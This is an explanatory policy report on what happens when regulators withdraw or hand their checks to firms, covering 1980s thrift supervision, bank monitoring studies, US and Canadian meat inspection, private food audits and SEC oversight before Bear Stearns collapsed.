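The supervisors left soon after Congress, in 1980 and 1982, had given thrifts new powers to invest in commercial property, a business that few of their managers knew. Kandrac and Schlusche measured risk as the percentage of each thrift's assets held in three kinds of investment: loans on commercial buildings, loans for buying and developing land, and stakes in subsidiaries that could do business forbidden to the thrift itself. They studied only federally chartered thrifts, which all faced the same rules,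 so differences in regulation could not explain differences between districts.

Their difference-in-differences equation can be simplified as follows:

risky investments = thrift's usual level + national change by that date + γ × (ninth district, after the move) + effect of other conditions + unexplained remainder

The first two terms account for lasting differences between thrifts and for changes that affected the whole country. The term in brackets equals one for a ninth-district thrift from December 1983 onward and zero otherwise, so γ is the extra change in the ninth district after the supervisors left. The "other conditions" include local unemployment, income, the importance of oil, and the thrift's finances at the end of 1982. Kandrac and Schlusche used 1982 finances because the loss of supervision might have affected later figures.

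Risky investments in the ninth district and elsewhere moved in parallel before September 1983, even as the new investment powers took effect. This supports the method's assumption that they would have continued to move in parallel if the supervisors had not left.

Kandrac and Schlusche estimated γ at 5.0 percentage points of assets without adjusting for other conditions, and at between 3.3 and 3.6 points with adjustments. These estimates are averages for the period to June 1985. The gap kept widening, to more than 7 points by the end of 1985. The district's thrifts had held 9.8 percent of their assets in such investments at the end of 1982, so an extra 5 points was an increase of about half.

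Thrifts had little capital to absorb losses on these investments. By the mid-1980s, their tangible capital, which leaves out assets such as goodwill, averaged less than 1 percent of total assets. An average thrift that put an extra 5 percent of its assets into property and lost a fifth of that money would have lost all its tangible capital.

The unsupervised thrifts also grew about 15 to 21 percent faster than thrifts elsewhere, and their reported capital ratios improved slightly because of accounting. With all adjustments, reported capital rose by 0.3 percentage points of assets relative to other districts, but questionable items such as goodwill and deferred losses rose by 1.3 points. The thrifts' underlying capital therefore fell by 1 point, which an official relying on the headline ratio in their filings would have mistaken for an improvement.

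### Oil, Texas and other explanations

The most obvious rival explanation is oil, because several ninth-district states depended on it and the long boom had encouraged speculation in land. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore repeated the comparison with different groups. Each estimate in the table is the extra increase in risky investments, in percentage points of assets.

| Comparison | Before adjustments | With all adjustments |
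|---|---|---|
| Ninth district and all other districts | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Arkansas and Missouri | 9.1 | 5.0 |
| Ninth district and five other oil states | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Texas and the rest of the ninth district | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Commercial banks in the ninth district and elsewhere | Near zero | Near zero |

Arkansas and Missouri are neighbours of similar size with almost no oil, but only Arkansas lost its supervisors. An oil boom cannot easily explain the larger estimate for this pair, though that estimate comes from a small sample and is less precise. Slides that Kandrac and Schlusche presented in January 2019 give estimates between 2.9 and 4.1 points, depending on the adjustments, for the comparison with Kansas, Montana, North Dakota, Oklahoma and Wyoming. Texas thrifts increased their risky investments no more than thrifts in the other four states that lost supervisors,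 despite their reputation for recklessness.

Another check paired each of the district's 167 federally chartered thrifts with the most similar thrift elsewhere, using 15 characteristics such as age, size, capital and types of loan. The two groups differed significantly on 12 of the 15 before the pairing and on none afterwards. The estimated effect was about the same as in the full sample.

Kandrac and Schlusche used commercial banks as a placebo test, a check for an effect where there should be none. These banks operated in the same local economies as the thrifts and could make the same kinds of property loan, but they had different supervisors. Each thrift was matched with the two most similar commercial banks in the same district, urban with urban and rural with rural. If a regional property boom had caused the thrifts' extra risk-taking, the banks should have taken more risk too, but they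 did not.

Property lending was a new power for thrifts but not for commercial banks, which weakens this test. Thrifts in a booming region might have rushed into it even under close supervision, though the Arkansas result makes this less likely. Kandrac and Schlusche also considered whether thrifts were gambling because they had suddenly lost capital, but weak and strong thrifts responded to the loss of supervision in much the same way.

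The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A single event hit the whole district at once, but Kandrac and Schlusche calculated their margins of error as though different counties supplied largely separate evidence. Something else particular to the district's thrifts could also have happened at the same time.

### More failures, and costlier ones

Kandrac and Schlusche estimated how many thrifts failed because of the extra risk. Thrifts in the other eleven districts were more likely to fail if they held more of these investments, and the estimate applies that relationship to the ninth district. By this estimate, the extra risk raised a thrift's probability of failing by about 5 percentage points, compared with a failure rate of 26 percent elsewhere. That amounts to roughly 24 additional failures, which would have cost the insurance fund about $5.4 billion at the district's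 average cost per failure. Kandrac and Schlusche call the method naive, and the total is best read as an order of magnitude.

Thrift failures in the ninth district also cost more. Between 1983 and 1990, the fund's losses on failed thrifts there equaled 81 percent of the thrifts' assets, more than twice the share in the next most expensive district. Commercial banks that failed in the same five states cost 16 percent of their assets, which was not unusual nationally. Adjusted for the condition of the thrift and the local economy, losses on failed thrifts were still about 30 percentage points higher in the district than elsewhere.

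Part of the extra cost came from bad loans, since buyers of failed thrifts took over fewer of their assets and left more with the fund. The rest came from delays in closing failing thrifts, because an insolvent thrift that stays open can keep making risky investments with insured deposits. A year before closure, the odds that a failing thrift was already below the legal minimum for capital were about three times as high in the ninth district as elsewhere.

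The evidence on costs is weaker than the evidence on risk-taking because too few thrifts failed before 1983 to compare costs before and after the move. These figures compare districts only in the years after it, so they cannot show whether failures in the five states had always been unusually expensive.

### The emergency examinations of 1986

At the start of 1986, the chairman of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board asked the other districts for help. Ten of the eleven lent staff, while San Francisco kept its own because thrifts in California were also in trouble. About 250 examiners and supervisors spent six weeks in the ninth district. Joe Selby, a veteran supervisor who joined the Dallas office around then, later told the Senate that the number of examinations more than tripled from 1985. Many thrifts had their first full examination in two or three years.

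The visits led to a 76 percent rise in enforcement actions over the previous year and more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice. Once the outsiders arrived, the gap in risky investments between the ninth district and other districts also stopped widening. This is some of the study's most useful evidence, because a lasting feature of the region is less likely to explain a change that began when supervision fell and stopped when it returned.

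But oil prices collapsed in the same months, so many thrifts in Texas and Louisiana would probably have slowed their property lending anyway. The detailed estimates also end in June 1986, too soon after the visits to separate their effect from that of oil prices. If the examiners did stop the risk-taking, they did so without knowing the local thrifts, so the operation could be a model for agencies that need to rebuild inspection quickly.

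### Why nobody took over the work

The critics' argument from the opening section only partly fits this case. The loss of staff did lead to missed checks, and the lost skill was slow to replace. But the thrifts did not formally become their own supervisors, and no outside auditor stepped in. Most of the supervisors' work went undone.

Thrifts had little reason to take over the supervisors' work. Unlike an aircraft manufacturer waiting for a certificate, a thrift didn't need a supervisor's approval to make a property loan. Fewer visits therefore didn't delay its lending, and a manager who wanted to grow quickly had good reason to welcome them.

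The office moved for political and geographical reasons unrelated to the health of its thrifts, which makes the comparison informative. The federal order to reduce staff came afterwards and hampered the recovery. The ninth district lost nearly all its field supervisors at once, just as thinly capitalised firms entered an unfamiliar business. The case therefore shows that losing supervisors can do serious harm, but not what happens when a legislature cuts a budget by a tenth. A smaller or slower loss might do much less damage. Banks may also read deliberate cuts, such as those to American bank supervision in 2025 and 2026, as a sign of what the government wants from them.

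### When the Federal Reserve watched small banks less

Private monitoring did partly replace public monitoring in a later case. In March 2006 the Federal Reserve (the Fed) raised the asset threshold for filing detailed quarterly accounts from $150 million to $500 million for bank holding companies, which own one or more banks. About 1,300 companies switched to a much shorter statement, and most dropped out of the Fed's off-site analysis, in which staff compare each company with others of similar size. The number of small companies in two of these comparison groups fell from 1,425 to 172.

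*The Value of Regulators as Monitors* (Bisetti 2024) examined how this affected the companies' shareholders. A 2019 draft compared 108 listed companies below the new threshold with 100 somewhat above it, before and after the change. The market-to-book ratio, a company's stock market value divided by the value of its equity in the accounts, fell by 7 percent at the companies the Fed now watched less, relative to the larger ones. For the average affected company, this was a loss of about $4 million. Banks often complain that supervision is a burden, but if so, reducing it should have raised these companies' value.

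The companies also spent 25 percent more on consultants, auditors and other professionals, or about $27,000 a quarter, with the extra money going mainly to internal controls. Bisetti argues that the Fed had been checking managers' figures at no charge to shareholders, who then had to pay for the checking themselves. According to the published abstract of *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*, banks "appear to compensate" for weaker surveillance with costly internal audits.

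That extra spending accounts for only about a quarter of the lost value. Bisetti attributes the rest to managers who used their greater freedom to benefit themselves, mostly because other explanations, such as changes in debt or in how easily the shares traded, did not fit. Some direct evidence supports this. When funding costs rose in the financial crisis, companies below the threshold inflated their reported profits by setting aside less money for bad loans than their performance justified.

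This case is closer to what the critics describe than the thrift case is, because private checking grew where public checking shrank. But the Fed acted to spare small companies paperwork, not because it had run out of staff. The new checking also served shareholders, who want honest accounts from managers but do not always want less risk, because deposit insurance covers part of the loss if a bank fails.

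Bisetti found no clear increase in the riskiness of the companies' shares, whereas risk surged among thrifts in the 1980s. One likely reason is that every bank inside these companies still had its own federal supervisor. Companies that also owned businesses that only the Fed oversaw lost as much as nine percentage points more value.

### Distance, strictness and cost

Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, studied banks after an American regulator closed the field offices that had overseen them. The banks paid out more cash, borrowed more relative to their capital and lent more than similar banks at the same time and place, all of which raised their risk of failure. In a 2017 summary, Gopalan and colleagues reported stronger effects where a closure had lengthened the supervisor's drive to the bank. They think distance makes it harder for supervisors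 to gather information that isn't in financial statements, such as an impression of a manager's competence.

Gopalan and colleagues concluded that the benefits of having supervisors near banks outweighed the risk of regulatory capture. A supervisor who lives near a bank may grow too friendly with the people who run it, which is an argument for moving supervision to a distant headquarters.

Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, reached a similar result. They also found that banks that had lost their local regulatory office suffered larger loan losses and failed more often during the financial crisis, in 2008 and 2009. Regulators choose which offices to close, however, so the closures were less accidental than the move from Little Rock. During the COVID-19 pandemic, examiners suddenly stopped visiting banks in person. Shin, in *The Effect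 of Off-Site Examination*, a thesis at Washington University in St. Louis, found that banks far from a field office then took more risk than banks close to one.

Most of this research finds benefits from closer supervision. Hirtle and Kovner (2020), in *Bank Supervision*, a review of the field, found that more intensive supervision reduces risk-taking, but that researchers agree less about its drawbacks. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* reports safer loans at the large banks that supervisors watched most closely, with no loss of growth or profit. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, found that stricter supervision during the financial crisis made banks recognise losses sooner, sped up closures and lowered the deposit insurer's costs. However, Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of conference slides, lists tighter credit as a drawback.

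Supervisors' leniency matters as well as their number. Many American banks alternate between state and federal supervisors on a fixed schedule. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues (2014) used this rotation to compare how the two treated the same bank. Federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors, and banks failed more often in states whose supervisors were especially lenient. Kandrac and Schlusche contrast their own result with that study, which they say found no link between leniency and the number of examiners. The two findings may be compatible, because state agencies differ moderately in size, while the ninth district went from a working staff to two men.

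## Meat and food since 1996: plant employees and private auditors in the inspector's place

Federal law bars American slaughterhouses from selling meat until government inspectors have examined every carcass, whereas a thrift could keep lending after its supervisors resigned. When there are too few inspectors, production slows or stops and the plant loses money. Meat companies therefore have the same reason as aircraft manufacturers to want a system that depends less on government staff.

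Since 1996, meat plants have come to write their own safety plans, and their employees now do much of the sorting that inspectors once did. The change was made partly because inspectors cannot see bacteria. Elsewhere in the food industry, where no law requires an inspector to be present, companies hire private auditors to visit suppliers that the government rarely inspects.

### From carcasses to safety plans

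The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, inspects meat, poultry and eggs. In 1906, when people worried mainly about diseased animals and filth, Congress passed the first of the laws FSIS enforces. In the traditional system, inspectors stand along the slaughter line. They look at each carcass and its organs, feel for lumps, cut into certain glands, tell plant employees what to trim, and condemn anything that trimming can't make fit to eat.

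Inspecting carcasses by sight, touch and smell catches tumours, abscesses and visible dung, but not Salmonella or the dangerous strains of E. coli. A National Academy of Sciences committee pointed this out in 1985. In 1993, undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box restaurant chain made more than 700 people ill and killed four children, although the beef had come from inspected plants.

In July 1996 FSIS adopted a rule based on Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a method the food company Pillsbury developed for astronauts' meals. Each plant lists the hazards in its process, finds the steps where it can control them, and sets a measurable limit for each step. It monitors those steps, decides in advance what to do when it misses a limit, checks that the plan works, and keeps records.

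A chicken plant, for example, might identify the growth of bacteria in warm carcasses as a hazard and the chiller as the place to control it. Its plan could set a limit of 40°F (4°C) for birds leaving the chiller, name the employee who takes their temperature every hour, and require the plant to hold back any that are warmer. A government inspector checks the records, watches the employee take a reading, and sometimes takes a separate one.

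HACCP is an example of what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation, and it works only if someone in government can recognise a bad plan. FSIS also tested raw products for Salmonella and limited how many samples could be positive, so it could measure results without relying on the plant's paperwork. In 2001, Supreme Beef, a Texas meat-grinding company, persuaded a federal appeals court that the government could not close a plant just for failing the Salmonella standard, which made that check much weaker.

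### The pilot and the courts

In 1997 FSIS began a pilot in 20 chicken, five turkey and five pig plants. Plant employees, rather than inspectors, sorted the carcasses, threw out those unfit to eat and trimmed the rest, according to FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026), one of two recent proposals to speed up slaughter.

In the original version, inspectors mostly watched the employees sort the carcasses. The inspectors' union, the American Federation of Government Employees, sued, and in 2000 a federal appeals court agreed that the law required government inspectors to examine the carcasses themselves rather than watch others do it. FSIS then posted an inspector at a fixed point on each line to look at every carcass after the employees had sorted it, and in 2002 the same court accepted that arrangement.

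Because of these rulings, the transfer in meatpacking is not legally a delegation. A Boeing engineer who serves as an FAA designee can make a finding on the government's behalf, but a slaughterhouse sorter can only remove a carcass or send it on to the inspector, who decides whether it passes. In practice, the inspector depends heavily on the sorter because the inspector has so little time to look at each carcass.

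### Who stands where on the line

FSIS turned the pilot into permanent systems for poultry in 2014 and for pigs in 2019. Plants can choose whether to join.

| | Older systems | New systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks out diseased or dirty carcasses | Government inspectors, who tell employees what to trim | Plant employees |
| Who decides whether a carcass passes | A government inspector | A government inspector, after employees have sorted and trimmed |
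| Inspectors on a chicken line | Up to four | One, just before the chiller |
| Inspectors away from the line, checking hygiene and records | Fewer, because most staff stand on the line | One for each poultry line on every shift |

In one older poultry system, an inspector examined 35 birds a minute, or one every 1.7 seconds. The new system has a single inspector on a line that can run at up to 140 birds a minute under the current limit. At that speed, the inspector has 0.43 seconds for each bird. FSIS argues this is enough because plant employees have already washed, trimmed and sorted the birds, so most will pass.

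The Code of Federal Regulations, under *Establishment responsibilities under the new swine slaughter inspection system*, requires plants to have written procedures for sorters to remove pig carcasses with blood poisoning or tapeworm larvae before they reach the inspector. Plants must also record how many carcasses their sorters throw out each day, and why. FSIS can review those records, but they don't include the carcasses that sorters missed.

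FSIS gave both of the reasons that Ayres and Braithwaite distinguish, efficiency and a shortage of public money. In *Modernization of Poultry Slaughter Inspection* (2014), it said that inspectors protect consumers better away from the line, where they can check hygiene, take samples and see whether a plant follows its plan. FSIS said its 2019 pig rule was also meant to "make better use of the Agency's resources" and remove obstacles to innovation. Opponents saw a staff cut, and the animal-welfare charity ASPCA, in *USDA Publishes Final Rule Allowing for Dangerous High-Speed Pig Slaughter*, put the reduction in government inspectors at pig plants at 40 percent.

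The poultry industry wanted faster lines than the 2014 rule allowed. FSIS had proposed a limit of 175 birds a minute but settled on 140, and the National Chicken Council, the industry's trade group, complained in *USDA finalizes poultry inspection modernization rule* (2014) that "politics have trumped sound science". The 20 chicken plants from the pilot were still allowed to run at up to 175.

### What the pilot proved

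Government auditors thought FSIS had learned too little from its pilot. GAO warned in 2001 that the plants had volunteered and that the pilot had no proper comparison group, so its results might not apply to other plants. In 2013 GAO found that FSIS had judged the chicken plants on two short periods instead of the whole pilot, and it doubted that five pig plants could support conclusions about the rest of the industry.

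The Department of Agriculture's inspector general reported the same year that FSIS had never properly assessed whether the pig pilot made food safer, though the pilot had been running for about 15 years. Three of the ten pig plants with the most recorded violations in the country were in the pilot. That number is hard to interpret because pilot plants also had more inspectors looking for violations away from the line.

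FSIS reads the record more favourably. Its *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System (NSIS)* (2026), the second of the recent proposals, cites findings that pilot pig plants complied better with hygiene rules and had Salmonella rates equal to or lower than those of other plants. In a 2019 risk assessment, the agency concluded that moving inspectors off the line was unlikely to increase Salmonella on pig carcasses.

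Neither finding shows that faster lines are safe. The five pilot pig plants processed between 885 and 1,295 pigs an hour in 2013, and their average of 1,099 was slightly below the ordinary legal limit of 1,106. So the pilot mostly tested a change in who sorts the carcasses, at speeds that were already legal.

When FSIS abolished the speed limit for plants in the new pig system in 2019, the United Food and Commercial Workers union sued. In March 2021 a federal court in Minnesota restored the limit because FSIS had invited comments on worker safety but not considered them. The court left the new division of work between inspectors and employees in place. The inspector general had also criticised the agency in 2020 for not being open enough about the data behind its worker safety analysis.

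### The 2026 proposals

FSIS published both line-speed proposals on February 19, 2026. One would raise the limit from 140 to 175 a minute for chickens and from 55 to 60 for turkeys. The other would let pig plants in the new system choose their own speed as long as they maintained process control, which FSIS defines as a safety system that works as intended and consistently controls hazards. The inspector in charge could still order a plant to slow down.

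At 1,106 pigs an hour, an inspector has 3.3 seconds for each carcass. Since 2022, six plants have run at up to 1,450 an hour under trial waivers, which leaves 2.5 seconds. These plants slaughtered about 19 percent of the country's market pigs in 2024, so the trial was large. But the proposal sets no upper limit on line speed, and the trial did not test speeds above 1,450.

According to FSIS, 1.63 percent of carcasses at the six plants tested positive for Salmonella after chilling, almost the same as the 1.66 percent in a national survey in 2010 and 2011. This is reassuring, but the plants collected their own samples, and the survey's margin of error ran from 0.82 to 2.51 percent. If the true national rate was near the bottom of that range, the rate at the fast plants was about twice as high. FSIS has no newer routine tests of its own to settle the matter, because it stopped routine Salmonella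 sampling of pig carcasses after the survey found so little.

The agency also compared violations at the six plants with those at large traditional plants from March 2022 to February 2025. The noncompliance rate for general sanitation was 0.73 percent at the fast plants and 5.86 percent at the traditional ones. The fast plants did slightly worse on HACCP records, though all those rates were below 0.2 percent. FSIS admitted only plants with good compliance records to the trial, so they would probably have done well at any speed.

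The evidence on chickens is stronger, because some plants have run at up to 175 birds a minute since the pilot. FSIS cites a peer-reviewed study of data from 2018 and 2019 that found no significant increase in Salmonella at plants with waivers for higher speeds. Here too, plants had to meet certain criteria to get a waiver, so the study supports faster lines at well-run plants more than at all plants.

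#### The industry's case

Companies say that faster lines would lower prices without reducing the government's authority. The Meat Institute, a trade association, points out in *USDA FSIS Line Speed Rules will Improve Affordability of Pork and Poultry* (2026) that inspectors would still examine every live animal and carcass and could still slow or stop the line. The institute has supported the changes under four administrations.

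In *NCC submits comments supporting USDA proposal to increase chicken line speeds* (2026), the National Chicken Council, an industry group, also reports that Salmonella illnesses per million pounds of chicken eaten have fallen by 9.2 percent since 2017, the year it gives for the first waivers under the new system. But the figure covers chicken from both fast and slow plants, and changes in farming, chilling or cooking could explain the decline.

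In its middle scenario for the pig proposal, FSIS expects benefits to the industry of about $262 million a year and savings of $1.6 million for the agency itself. The agency would presumably expect to save more if a shortage of public money were the main reason for the proposal. For the poultry proposal, the middle estimate is $386 million in yearly benefits and $202 million in costs.

#### The consumer groups' reply

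The Safe Food Coalition, an alliance of consumer groups and the food workers' union, objects that FSIS has not meaningfully defined process control. Its *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026) on pigs argues that inspectors will face pressure to approve a plant's controls whatever the tests show. The 2019 rule removed the Salmonella standard for pig carcasses and let each plant choose its own microbiological tests, so FSIS cannot readily compare plants.

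The coalition also quotes FSIS's own 2012 statement that faster poultry lines would be expected to increase Salmonella on carcasses unless plants did something to compensate. An inspector who complained in 2018 described lines running "so fast it is impossible to see anything on the carcass". That is one person's account, and it does not show how often contaminated meat got through. The coalition also opposes the higher limits for poultry in its separate *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026).

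An increase in illness could also go unnoticed. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has stopped actively tracking six of the eight germs that its FoodNet surveillance programme used to follow. It still actively tracks Salmonella, but not Yersinia, which the coalition describes as almost exclusively associated with pork. The coalition cites estimates that one species of Yersinia causes almost 117,000 illnesses and 35 deaths a year.

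A standard for finished products would address some of these objections. A plant could run at any speed if government tests showed that its meat was clean enough. FSIS has moved away from that approach. In April 2025 it withdrew a proposal that would have barred the sale of raw poultry with high levels of certain Salmonella strains.

#### Whether the proposals are final

Public comment closed on April 20, 2026. In July FSIS was still working toward a final poultry rule, according to the National Chicken Council's *OIRA releases 2026 regulatory plan and unified agenda* (2026). OIRA, the White House office that reviews major rules before publication, had no FSIS rule under review on September 8 (*Executive Order Submissions Under Review*, 2026). Neither proposal appears to have become final by early December.

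Since July 20, 2026, routine checks have not required anyone to cut open the lymph nodes in a pig's jaw or feel its internal organs. Before then, government inspectors did this work in traditional plants, and the plant's own sorters did it in plants under the new system. FSIS's *Visual Post-Mortem Inspection in Swine Slaughter Establishments* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that the diseases concerned have other visible signs and that inspectors now condemn few pigs.

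The scientific case for fewer hands-on checks is respectable. The European Food Safety Authority recommended in 2011 that inspectors stop routinely cutting and handling pig carcasses, because this can spread bacteria between them, and the European Union changed its rules in 2014. But the American rule also loosens the table that sets how many inspectors a traditional plant needs, and the agency openly gave "FSIS staffing needs" as one reason. Dropping the hands-on checks did not transfer any work to firms.

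### The inspectors who left

FSIS lost 786 inspection and veterinary staff, or 11 percent, between January 2025 and June 2026. Zaks (2026) reported the figures in *FSIS Staffing Losses Put Small Meat Processing at Risk* for the National Sustainable Agriculture Coalition, which represents small farms, among others. The starting numbers in the table below are calculated from her losses and percentages, so they are approximate.

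| Job | Staff lost | Percentage lost | Approximate number at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food inspectors, who examine animals, carcasses and processed products | 463 | 56 | 830 |
| Public health veterinarians, who supervise inspectors and judge difficult cases | 177 | 27 | 660 |
| Consumer safety inspectors, who check plants' safety plans and hygiene | 106 | 2 | 5,300 |
| Compliance investigators | 40 | 28 | 140 |

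Part of the 56 percent fall could reflect changes in job titles. If FSIS promoted or reclassified some food inspectors as consumer safety inspectors, they would move from the first row to the third. The third row shrank slightly overall, but departures could have outnumbered these arrivals. Counting the two groups together avoids this problem, and shows a loss of 569 of about 6,100 people, or roughly 9 percent.

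Another reason for caution is that plants can't slaughter without an inspector, so if more than half of the people examining carcasses had really gone, many lines should have stopped. Consumer safety inspectors have probably taken over some of that work. But reclassification between these jobs cannot explain the total loss of 786 or the departure of more than a quarter of the veterinarians.

Zaks argues that small plants will suffer most, because fewer inspectors must now cover the same number of plants. Unlike a thrift without supervisors, a small slaughterhouse can't operate if no inspector is available during its working hours. It also has fewer employees to spare for sorting, so the new systems help it less than they help a large plant.

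These losses cannot explain why plant employees took over sorting, because the HACCP rule came almost 30 years earlier, followed by the pilot in 1997 and the permanent systems in 2014 and 2019. The switch to plant sorting may have caused some of the losses, since an agency that needs one inspector on a chicken line instead of four needs fewer inspectors. The losses could still make the existing system less safe, because it relies on staff away from the line to check the plants' work, and a short-staffed supervisor may fill the legally required post on the line first.

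### Canada's divided plants

Canada allows an unusually direct comparison between meat plants with and without daily government inspection. On October 1, 2026, it ended daily inspection at plants that do not export to the United States. Plants that do are still inspected daily because American trade rules require it, according to Canadian Food Inspection Agency documents described in CP24's *Changes to inspection rules at food plants putting safety at risk* (2026).

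The timing fits the critics' argument. The agency's workforce fell 9 percent, from 6,833 employees in 2024 to 6,207 at the end of March 2026. The Agriculture Union, which represents the inspectors, reported in *Jobs cuts at CFIA will lead to a food safety crisis* (2026) that the agency had announced further job cuts in January as part of a government-wide spending review. Daily visits ended eight months later.

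The agency calls the change a "reallocation" and says its inspectors will concentrate on plants with higher risks or poor records. It is moving about C$30 million within its existing budget, which it says will pay for around 250 new inspection and oversight positions. Milton Dyck, the union's president, replied that the agency had replaced a written standard with "a black box", because it has not said how often an inspector will visit an ordinary plant.

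This is what the opening section calls targeting by risk, with longer gaps between inspections at some plants. No company has received the power to approve its own meat. But Canadian food plants already have to keep written safety plans, which are the main protection on days when no inspector comes.

Dyck warned that fewer inspections could lead to a repeat of the 2008 Listeria outbreak, which killed 22 people who had eaten meat from a Maple Leaf Foods plant in Ontario. But that plant was already under government inspection. A federal inquiry later found that the plant's own tests had repeatedly detected Listeria on equipment, that the company had not recognised the pattern, and that no rule required it to tell the inspector. Even an inspector who was there every day could still have missed the danger without access to the test results.

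The divided system could provide better evidence than the American pilots did. Researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare contamination at domestic plants with contamination at plants exporting to the United States. Exporters are probably larger and may already have been improving faster, so the comparison would need several years of data from before October 2026. It would also need laboratory samples taken equally often at both groups of plants, rather than counts of recorded violations.

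### Audits that food companies buy

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees most food other than meat and poultry, and no law requires an FDA inspector to be present while a factory operates. In 2010 the inspector general of the FDA's parent department reported that 56 percent of food facilities had gone at least five years without an FDA inspection. Supermarkets and food manufacturers wanted some assurance about their suppliers between inspections, so they asked for private audits. The supplier usually chose and paid the auditor.

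Peanut Corporation of America passed its audits easily, and in 2008 an auditor from AIB International rated its plant in Blakely, Georgia, "superior". Within months, the company's peanut products had caused a Salmonella outbreak that made more than 700 people ill and was linked to nine deaths. The company's own tests had repeatedly found Salmonella, and it had shipped the products anyway. Emails released by a House committee showed that the auditor had told the plant's staff in advance that he was coming and that they needed to get the plant ready.

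Another customer, Nestlé, found the problem by sending its own auditors to the company's plants, and declined to buy from the company. Those auditors worked for a buyer that would suffer if the peanuts were contaminated, whereas AIB worked for the seller. Economists later ran experiments on how auditors' pay affects their reports.

In July 2011 a private auditor gave Jensen Farms, a Colorado melon grower, a score of 96 out of 100. About a week later people began falling ill from Listeria in its cantaloupes, and the outbreak killed 33 people. The auditor had recorded that the farm washed its melons in water without disinfectant, but took off no points for it. Congressional investigators found that the audit had followed common industry practice rather than the FDA's stricter advice. The FDA had never inspected the packing facility.

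These cases partly fit the critics' argument. Public inspection was limited, and private auditors did some of the checking. But the FDA had not handed over its legal duties, and food companies wanted audits partly to protect their brands and limit their liability. The harm came when buyers treated a private auditor's certificate as though a public inspector had issued it.

### Accredited auditors under the 2011 law

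Congress responded to the run of outbreaks with the Food Safety Modernization Act of January 2011. The law required the FDA or its state partners to inspect high-risk American food facilities at least every three years and others every five. It also required most food factories to do hazard planning similar to HACCP.

The law gave private auditors an official role only for imported food. The FDA recognises accreditation bodies, which approve auditors, who certify foreign farms and factories. An importer can use a certificate to bring food in faster, and the FDA can demand one for food it considers especially risky. The FDA can also withdraw an auditor's accreditation. These auditors must avoid financial conflicts of interest and tell the FDA immediately if they find a serious danger to public health. The auditors who inspected Peanut Corporation and Jensen Farms had no such duties to the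 government.

This design resembles the supervised private inspection that Ayres and Braithwaite favoured, but it still needs a public agency that can check the auditors. GAO reported in January 2025 that the FDA had missed its inspection targets since 2018. The FDA averaged 917 inspections of foreign food facilities a year, against a target of 19,200, which GAO partly blamed on a shortage of investigators. Nothing suggests that accredited auditors made up the difference, since certification is voluntary for most imports.

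### Passing routine inspections to the states

CBS News reported in April 2025 that the FDA was planning to hand most of its routine food inspections to state and local governments. Shortly before, the FDA's parent department had announced that it was dismissing about 3,500 FDA employees. The cuts officially spared inspectors but removed many of their support staff. Supporters of the inspection plan thought it would free federal inspectors for foreign factories and emergencies.

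The proposal would transfer inspections to state governments, not to firms. State inspectors already did many of these inspections under contract, often in addition to their own visits to the same factories, so using them more could avoid duplication. They do not depend on the food company for their fee, and they can usually enforce state law if they find a problem.

The FDA risks losing track of what the states do. In 2011 the inspector general found that some states had not completed the inspections they had agreed to do, and that the FDA had done too few checks on inspectors in about a third of the states it paid. State inspectors acting for the FDA had also visited the Peanut Corporation plant in Georgia before the outbreak and reported only minor problems.

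## Banks since 2004: supervisors who rely on the bank's own models and auditors

Many food factories go years without a federal inspection, but government examiners are in regular contact with every large American bank. Those examiners now check less for themselves. After 2004, large financial firms used their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. Since late 2025, the Federal Reserve has told examiners to let a bank's internal auditors confirm that the bank has fixed a problem.

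### Five investment banks under voluntary supervision

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American securities markets and broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for themselves and their customers. In 2004 it began supervising the parent companies of the largest investment banks, although no law gave any agency authority over them. The banks wanted a supervisor because the European Union would otherwise have restricted their business there.

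Under the new Consolidated Supervised Entities programme, a parent company agreed to let the SEC oversee its whole group. In return, its broker-dealer could use mathematical models instead of the SEC's standard formula to calculate its capital, the excess of assets over debts that absorbs losses. Christopher Cox, then chairman of the SEC, said in a 2008 speech that the five largest investment banks volunteered in 2004 and 2005. They were Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

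The programme had about 13 people monitoring the five groups in teams of three, mainly through meetings and informal conversations with the banks' staff, and seven more carrying out inspections. These figures come from *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), an audit by the agency's Office of Inspector General (OIG). The SEC had taken on a new job with a small staff, not lost a larger one, and it depended on the banks' own figures from the start.

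#### The collapse of Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns had assets worth about 33 times its capital, so a fall of about 3 percent in their value would have wiped out its capital. Many of the assets were mortgage securities. In the week of March 10, 2008, lenders refused to renew its loans, even those backed by good collateral. By that Sunday, Bear Stearns had agreed to a sale to JP Morgan, with support from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

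Bear Stearns's own figures showed that it met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements until the end. Its liquidity, the money it could raise quickly, had risen from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to $21 billion in early March 2008. The programme required banks to plan for a year without unsecured loans, but nobody had planned for lenders to refuse to lend even against good collateral.

The SEC's staff knew that the bank's mortgage holdings exceeded its internal limits, that its leverage was high, and that its risk managers were persistently short-staffed and at times lacked expertise in mortgage securities. They did not make the bank cut its holdings or its debts. Albert Kyle, a finance professor who worked on the audit as an outside expert, found no sign that the staff had pressed the bank to raise capital before March 2008. He thought they behaved as if they had no mandate to do so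 while its official capital ratio stayed above 10 percent.

SEC OIG also found that the Commission had approved four of the five banks before its inspectors had finished their work. SEC staff had also allowed the banks' internal auditors, rather than the external auditors the programme's rule required, to do critical work on risk-management systems. The staff had no authority to make that exception.

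The audit did not investigate the cause of the collapse, so it cannot show that better oversight would have saved the bank. More inspectors might have helped the SEC finish its reviews on time, but the staff already knew about the main risks and did not act on them.

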